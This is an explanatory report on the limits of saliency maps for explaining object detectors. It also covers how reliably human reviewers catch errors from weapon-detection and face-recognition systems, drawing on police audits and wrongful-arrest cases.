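For object detectors, the result also depends on the detector. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied four explanation methods to three detectors, using 15 images for the random-weights test. Even Guided Backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0, with a score of 7. That detector lacks the type of unit where the method discards negative gradients, so the method behaves like plain gradients. On Faster R-CNN, it scored 1, and the randomised network's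 maps showed a checkerboard pattern. The scores came from judging the maps by eye, and the paper states in one place that every method passes and in another that Faster R-CNN fails.

Later researchers still use the tests but interpret the results more cautiously. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats passing as necessary but not sufficient, because a map can depend on the model and still be useless for the task. A method that fails one version of the test may also pass another. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a version by Yona and others that uses pictures combining several objects, and Guided Backpropagation passes it.

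The measure used to compare the maps can also change the result. *Playing the network backward* (2026) avoids one common measure, citing a 2023 finding by Binder and others that similarity can stay deceptively high because traces of the input image survive the randomisation. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after all the weights were randomised. But the most important tenth of the image overlapped with that in the original map by only 11%, about what chance would give.

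In the desert picture, for example, swapping the D-RISE values for the rock and the shadow produces a map that marks the wrong tile as most important, but its cosine similarity to the original map is 0.91.

Another common test deletes the regions that a map marks as important and measures how far the model's confidence falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that the result depends on the size of the deleted pieces, what replaces them and whether the tester measures confidence in the predicted class or the true one. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that larger models do not consistently produce better maps.

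### Can a map reveal a cue that nobody suspected?

A model can do well in a test by relying on a spurious cue, which is something that happens to accompany the target. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) give the example of a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner. To find out whether explanations reveal such cues, they added their own (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to one class of training images. They also trained models on images without these cues, so they knew which models relied on one.

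On images that contained the tag, the maps of models that relied on it highlighted it. On hand X-rays, these maps' similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the maps of models that ignored the tag also highlighted it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. On dog pictures, maps made with plain gradients matched the ideal slightly better for the sound model (0.76) than for the model that relied on the tag (0.71), so a developer who trusted the maps could have rejected the sound model.

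An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it, and the maps of those images showed no clear sign of a problem. The methods also worked poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown spurious cues. It compares explanations from models with and without such a cue, but a police force that buys one finished detector has no version without the cue to compare it with.

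### What the impossibility theorems prove

SHAP's mathematical properties do not solve these problems. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model would respond to a change in a feature. Their main theorem covers every method with two properties:

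- Completeness means that the values of all the features add up to the model's output for this image minus its average output for a baseline, such as an all-black image.
- Linearity means that if the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the value it would have on its own.

The theorem also assumes that the feature varies continuously and that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with functions made of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size are normally this flexible, but linear models are not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

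Suppose a model's score depends only on the brightness of one patch. The score is 0.2 when the patch is black, which is the baseline, and 0.7 at the brightness in the picture. A complete method must give the patch a value of 0.5, the difference between the two scores. It would give the same value whether the score was rising, falling or flat close to the actual brightness.

Under the theorem, any rule based only on these values has a worst-case specificity of at most 1 − sensitivity. If a rule is guaranteed to detect reliance on the patch at least 80% of the time, it will also raise a false alarm about 80% of the time or more for some models that don't rely on the patch. Ignoring the map and answering "yes" at random 80% of the time would do just as well in the worst case.

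Real training might not produce such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, with ten networks for each of three image collections. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the effect of changing individual pixels about as well as random guessing. Plain gradients were no better on images, although they sometimes did much better on tables of data. The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM or D-RISE, because their values don't add up in the way it requires, but this is not evidence that those methods work.

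*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry overlapping information, no ranking of their importance can be complete, faithful to each model and stable from one model to another. For example, if a tank's turret and gun always appear together, two equally accurate models can rank them in opposite orders. In the paper's tests with equally important features, the order flipped about half the time. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives worked examples in which even exact SHAP scores mislead about which features matter, and adds that the approximations in the software make this worse.

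### Do people notice more errors with a map?

An imperfect map could still be useful if it helped people notice mistakes. In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants knew that the model might rely on a spurious cue. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Model using a cue, no warning | Sound model, warning | Model using a cue, warning |
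|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad averages the saliency maps of several noisy copies of an image. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. Without a warning, participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, while those without explanations rated both the same. The explanations may have made participants slightly more cautious, but their median rating of 3 for the faulty model was not a rejection. Only participants who saw TCAV and had a warning rejected it.

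Other studies test whether people can predict a model's output. *Sparks of Explainability*, a 2025 work on explaining large vision models, describes several such experiments, one of them with 242 participants. People predicted a classifier's output less well with a map that marked eye-catching regions, but contained no information about the classifier, than with no map. Guided Backpropagation could also make predictions worse, since its maps resemble outlines of the image. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tests people's predictions using heatmaps that overlap the correct region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

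In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether each map gave them enough information and made them trust the classification, although more trust is better only when the classification is right.

Digital Shield's operators would have to dismiss more false alarms without dismissing more real targets, which is a different task from predicting a model's output or rating a saliency map. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a large study of image tasks by Nguyen and others, in which saliency maps were no more effective than showing people similar training images.

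To test Digital Shield directly, researchers could show operators alerts already known to be true or false, add maps to a random half of the alerts, and count both kinds of mistake. They should also give some operators meaningless maps, in case having something extra to look at makes people more careful. Al-Omari and colleagues suggest future studies of decision accuracy, speed and confidence.

### Why a map gives no error rate

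The software calculates a saliency map from the image, the model and its output, none of which establishes what was really there. In the example of the T-72 pictures, the maps would be identical whichever army owned the tanks. Measuring recall therefore requires correct labels, even if every detection has been explained.

A sensible saliency map does not show that an output is right. If a detector mistakes an umbrella for a rifle, the map may well highlight the umbrella's long, thin shape. A correct detection can also have a strange map. Petsiuk and colleagues found detectors that used a tap to help locate a sink and ski poles to recognise skis, which is reasonable as long as the objects usually appear together.

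A missed object usually has no explanation, because the detector produces no output to explain. Digital Shield generates explanations automatically only after a detection, so it would not have generated any for the roughly 12% of objects it missed in the test. An operator could request an explanation, but only after suspecting that something was there.

Gradient methods need a detection to start from, so they can't explain a missed object. D-RISE can if somebody draws a box around the object, because it can compare that box with the detector's output on masked copies of the image. A developer could use it on the mines that a detector missed in the American test, to see whether hiding part of the background makes a matching box appear. This wouldn't work during a real search, because nobody would know where to draw the box.

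### Testing a suspicion by editing images

Explanations are more useful for choosing what to test. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that repeatedly changing the input and rerunning the model can reveal what it responds to, but this can take many runs without a specific suspicion. Suppose the score can't change faster than the value of a pixel, and a developer wants to know whether a 5% change in one pixel can move the score by more than 1%. With *n* random changes, the chance of finding such an effect is 1 − 0.6^*n*, or 92% after five runs. If ten pixels can change together, the researchers estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to raise the chance above 90%. A developer who suspects a particular cue, such as a shadow, can add it to each image in a single edit.

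Adebayo and colleagues use such an edit to calculate a "spurious score". They take images that lack the cue and that the model does not assign to the suspect class, add the cue, and measure the share that the model now assigns to that class. Suppose a developer pastes a lorry-shaped shadow into 400 desert pictures in which the detector detected no lorry, and it now reports a lorry in 120 of them. The score is 30%. Adebayo and colleagues treated models scoring above 85% as relying on the cue and models scoring below 10% as sound, so this detector falls between the two.

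The developer also needs a control edit, because pasting anything into a picture might cause a false detection. If a pale patch of the same size makes the detector report a lorry in only eight of the 400 pictures, or 2%, the shadow itself accounts for about 28 percentage points of the false alarm rate. If such shadows appear in 5% of all pictures without lorries, and real ones have the same effect as pasted ones, they would add false alarms in about 1.4% of those pictures.

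Real shadows may have a different effect than edited ones, so the developer should also measure errors on unedited pictures. Suppose the detector raises a false alarm in 60 of 500 lorry-free pictures with long shadows (12%) but in only 15 of 500 without them (3%). Pictures with long shadows may also differ in other ways, such as haze or the colour of the light. Together, though, the two tests are strong evidence that shadows cause false alarms, because haze can't explain the result of the editing test and unnatural editing can't explain the errors in unedited pictures.

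### Searching directly for groups with many errors

A developer with labelled images can also look for errors through slice discovery, which doesn't use maps. Software describes each image by a list of numbers, often taken from inside a large image model, and groups images with similar numbers. It then ranks the groups by miss rate or false alarm rate. Someone looks through the worst groups and tries to work out what the images in each have in common, such as lorries parked under trees.

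Unlike a saliency map, this search can find missed objects, because the labels show where they are. It also gives an error rate for each group, but some groups will look bad by chance. Suppose a detector misses 10% of lorries under all conditions, and the software sorts 10,000 lorries into 200 groups of 50. About five groups will still have ten or more misses, a rate of at least 20%. The developer therefore has to check the worst groups on new images.

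Saliency maps have an advantage when all the labelled images share the same misleading cue. If every training and test picture of an enemy tank has snow in the background, a detector that responds to snow may do well in every group, so the search will not reveal the problem. A map that highlights the snow could prompt the developer to paste the tanks onto sand and run the detector again. In a case cited by Adebayo and colleagues, Ribeiro and others used LIME, a masking method, to show that a classifier relied on snow to recognise wolves. Adebayo and colleagues' own results suggest that such a cue is much easier to find when somebody already suspects the background.

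## Does a human check catch the machine's mistakes?

A person who checks each alert before anyone acts on it can remove many false positives, but also rejects some correct alerts and never sees the targets the machine missed. Police forces and security companies often cite this check in response to worries about false alarms. The Home Office did so when the bias in the Police National Database's software became public.

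### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a set of images contains 100 targets. The machine finds 90 of them and raises 1,000 false alerts. A reviewer then confirms 95% of the true alerts and rejects 90% of the false ones. The last two rows add a second reviewer whose mistakes are independent of the first one's.

| | True alerts left | False alerts left | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 90 | 1,000 | 90% | 8% |
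| One reviewer | 85.5 | 100 | 85.5% | 46% |
| Two reviewers, both must confirm | 81.2 | 10 | 81% | 89% |
| Two reviewers, either may confirm | 89.8 | 190 | 90% | 32% |

However many reviewers there are, recall can't rise above the machine's 90%, because the other ten targets never reach a reviewer's screen.

A single reviewer removes 900 false alerts but also dismisses 4.5 real targets, which is 200 false alerts removed for each target missed. In the concert hall example, a missed gun did 200 times as much harm as an unnecessary bag search, so reviewing alerts before a search would bring no net benefit. A review would be well worth doing before sending armed officers, because a false alert then does far more harm.

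Reviewers also apply their own thresholds. Under ZeroEyes' policy of warning a school when in doubt, they miss fewer real guns but pass on more false alarms, such as the clarinet. A correct review does not help if someone acts on the alert anyway, as the principal did at Kenwood High School.

### Searching separately

A person can find the targets that the machine missed only by looking at images it did not flag. Suppose the machine misses 10% of the targets, and a person who searches all the images without seeing the machine's results misses 20%. If their misses are independent, both miss the same 2% of the targets (0.10 × 0.20), so together they find 98%.

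Some targets are hard for both the machine and the person checking its work. If the machine misses ten of 100 guns and five of those are hidden under coats, the person can't see those five either. Finding four of the other five would bring the total found to 94%. The false alarms from both also add up, and someone has to look at every image, which is the work the machine was supposed to save.

Police already do something like this with pictures of unidentified suspects. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) gives figures that Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective, obtained from the force. Of 10,431 suspects' images identified in the year to March 2025, software identified 2,126 (about 20%) and people identified the rest. Neville, who founded a unit of officers who were unusually good at recognising faces, asks why the force is spending money on technology instead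 of staff. The figures are not enough to answer this, because they leave out how many of the images the software had searched and how long each identification took. But relying on the software alone could lose many identifications.

### Why the hardest mistakes reach the reviewer

The table assumes that every false alert is equally easy to reject. Suppose instead that 800 of the 1,000 false alerts are obvious mistakes, such as rocks, and 200 are close look-alikes. The reviewer rejects 99% of the obvious mistakes and 54% of the look-alikes, which is 90% overall. Of the 100 false alerts that remain, 92 are look-alikes. A second reviewer with the same abilities would leave about 42 false alerts, not the ten expected if the two reviewers' errors were independent, because the second reviewer finds the same look-alikes difficult.

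Face recognition software picks out the people in its database whose faces are most like the one in the picture, so a wrong candidate usually resembles the person police want. A larger database contains closer look-alikes, and better software may leave reviewers with fewer mistakes, but ones that are harder to catch.

People are bad at comparing the faces of strangers, even in good photographs. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked Australian passport officers to decide whether a photograph showed the person standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. They did no better than students on a similar task, and their accuracy was not related to length of service, though some officers did very well.

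Choosing from a list produced by software is harder still. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues used candidate lists from a system that checks passport applications for fraud. Participants made mistakes on more than half of the lists for adults. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points. The protection provided by a trained operator checking every match could therefore vary widely, depending on the training and on who received it.

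### When real targets are rare

Reviewers also miss real targets more often when those targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a simplified version of checking luggage.

| Share of pictures with a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

If alert reviewers behaved the same way and the machine found 90% of targets, the two together would catch 84% of targets when half the alerts were real and 63% when one in 100 was. These figures are only illustrative, because a reviewer checking a marked box has less to search than someone checking a whole bag. Still, a test in which half the alerts are real probably overestimates how well reviewers will do at a school door, where almost no alerts are real.

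True matches can be rare in police searches too. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* (2025) reports that Police Scotland obtained 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches in 2023–24, or about 2%. The Metropolitan Police's *Retrospective facial recognition equality impact assessment* gives 3,147 matches passed to investigators from 7,745 searches in the first half of 2025, or 41%. The Metropolitan Police may have better pictures, more of its suspects in the database, or reviewers who are more willing to pass on a doubtful face. The two forces may also count matches differently. Neither total shows how many matches were correct.

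### Deferring to the machine

Reviewers are more likely to reject an alert when targets are rare, but more likely to accept it when they trust the machine. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some saw each pair with a label showing whether a computer or a person had supposedly judged the faces to match. The labels shifted the ratings by a full step on the scale, whether they were attributed to a computer or a person. They did not change how well volunteers could tell matching from non-matching pairs, but a "match" label made volunteers more likely to call any pair a match.

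An older experiment found the same tendency outside face recognition. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, with or without a computer that warned them of events needing a response. When the computer failed to give a warning, students using it responded to about 59% of the events, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. When it gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, although their instruments were correct.

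The missed warnings matter if guards are expected to notice what a detector overlooks. A guard watching the same screen without a detector might find more of those targets than one who waits for an alarm. However, students in a laboratory may be less careful than officers whose mistakes have consequences, but the officers may be more tired and have less time.

### What the police inspectorate found

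In March and April 2026, HM Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency for a report on retrospective face recognition. The official rule is that a match is intelligence, meaning a lead to follow up, and an investigator must find other evidence before taking action. Some less experienced investigators did not know this, according to the report, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight of retrospective facial recognition*, published that November.

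In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on facial recognition software, "which led to inappropriate investigative action", according to the watchdog's report, quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* explains that the inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the software's known bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Many forces lacked the records needed to tell what their searches had led to, so the inspectors' uncertainty is not evidence that the bias had no effect.

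A Home Office survey published at the same time suggests that the misunderstanding is common. About a third of the officers wrongly thought that a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification, or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not remember any training on face recognition in the past year. The survey covered 779 users of the Police National Database, 13% of those eligible, and they may not be typical.

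Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their search records. LBC gives the results for the 43 forces in England and Wales.

| Audit result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Auditor could not access the database | 2 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

So only 12 forces could show that they had met the requirement. Even if every force complied, the audits would catch few individual mistakes. If a force made ten arrests a year on uncorroborated matches, a random audit of 1% of searches would have only about a 10% chance of including any of the searches behind those arrests. Auditing every search that led to an arrest would be a better use of the same effort.

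The inspectors counted more than 300,000 search requests a year, so Big Brother Watch went too far when it responded that police "aren't even logging" their use of the technology. The gap is in recording why officers searched and what they did with the result. The group's broader concern is reasonable, and it cites the case of Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours after Thames Valley Police's software matched him to footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles from his home in Southampton. He told New Statesman that he had never been to Milton Keynes.

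The inspectors made 16 recommendations, including that every force have a local policy by mid-2027 and that investigators be better trained. Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the database for the National Police Chiefs' Council, replied that work on these areas had already begun.

### How a lead became an arrest in Florida

In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from a stranger in a supermarket car park, then found out it was stolen. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* describes how investigators at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran surveillance footage of the seller through face recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match". The investigators then showed the buyer and his brother a photo line-up. Police arrested Richardson in North Carolina, where he lived, 400 miles from Jacksonville.

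His time cards showed he was at work during the sale. He still spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges. He said he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

The sheriff's office replied that it was "incorrect to assume that facial recognition was the deciding factor". It may have had evidence that is not public, but the only other step Reason identifies is the line-up, and a line-up based on a face match is not independent of that match. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, makes this argument in a lawsuit for Robert Dillon. Police in nearby Jacksonville Beach arrested him over an attempted child abduction after a search by an investigator from the same sheriff's office flagged him, although he lived 300 miles away. When the software picks an innocent man, it does so because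 he looks like the culprit. Police then choose the other people in the line-up because they look like him, so he may well be the closest to the face the witness remembers.

We can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a face match has a 20% chance of being right, and a witness who sees six photographs picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. The witness would pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time if the suspect looked no more like the culprit than the other five people did, but perhaps 40% of the time if the software had chosen him because he resembled the culprit.

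| Chance that the suspect is guilty | Ordinary suspect | Suspect chosen for his resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Before the line-up | 20% | 20% |
| After one witness picks him | 60% | 27% |
| After two witnesses pick him | 90% | 36% |

An investigator who believed the middle column would think the two witnesses had nearly settled the case. Even the last column overstates the strength of their evidence, because it is calculated as if the witnesses were independent, and the same resemblance could mislead both.

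Richardson's time cards were evidence that didn't depend on his appearance. Suppose half of innocent suspects would have such a record, but only 1 in 100 guilty ones would. The record would then cut the odds of guilt by a factor of 50, so even the investigator's mistaken 90% probability of guilt would fall to about 15%.

The sheriff, T.K. Waters, had said of Dillon's case that if an officer offered him a match as grounds for arrest, "I would probably kick you out of my office". A rule against arrests based on a match alone would not have protected Richardson, because the investigators also had a line-up. The 2024 settlement in Detroit rules out warrants based only on a match and a line-up.

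The ACLU has identified at least 15 people, including Richardson and Dillon, whom American police have arrested since 2019 after false matches. There may be more, because some defendants may never learn that police used the software. Nobody has published the total number of arrests that began with a match, so these cases do not give an error rate.

### What helps reviewers

Reviewers need few enough alerts to look at each one properly. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that most people respond to alarms about as often as they expect them to be genuine. Someone who responds this way to a system with 25% precision will ignore about three-quarters of its alerts, including real ones.

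Raising a detector's alert threshold can increase the number of targets that staff act on, even though the machine finds fewer. Suppose a detector finds 95% of targets at a low threshold, but raises so many false alerts that hurried reviewers confirm only 80% of the true ones. Staff then act on 76% of all targets. If a higher threshold reduces the detector's share to 88% but gives reviewers time to confirm 95% of those, staff act on 84%. Analysts who approve military targets may face the same problem when software supplies targets faster than they can check them, but no published measurements show how their error rate changes with the pace.

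Hidden test cases are alerts with known answers that managers mix into the ordinary work, as airports do with threat image projection. They measure how often each reviewer confirms a false match or rejects a true one, but a few of them probably won't stop reviewers from missing rare targets. If one alert in 1,000 is real and managers add one test target for every 50 alerts, reviewers still see a target only about 2% of the time. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), by Wolfe and colleagues, found that people missed a much larger share of targets at that level than when targets were common. Short practice sessions with common targets and immediate feedback on every answer did help, and people stayed more alert when targets became rare again.

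For face matches, a second reviewer should not see the software's score or the first reviewer's decision, because Howard and colleagues found that the labels alone moved people's judgements. Combining independent judgements also improves accuracy. In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018), specialists and software independently rated 20 difficult pairs of faces. Averaging one examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm was more accurate than averaging two examiners' ratings. Police reviewers normally see only the candidates the software has selected, so they don't get the full benefit of an independent opinion. Adding a saliency map would not make the reviewer more independent, and the studies of such maps give little reason to expect fewer mistakes.

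Blind review can't fix a case like Richardson's if he really does look like the thief, because a careful second reviewer may agree with the first. Investigators need evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's appearance, such as phone records, fingerprints or a call to his employer. This reasoning and known wrongful arrests support requiring such evidence before an arrest, but no published trial appears to have measured how many wrongful arrests the rule prevents or how many correct ones it delays. The British forces that must now write their own policies could start to measure this by recording what other evidence officers had at the time of each arrest that followed a match, and whether they arrested the right person.
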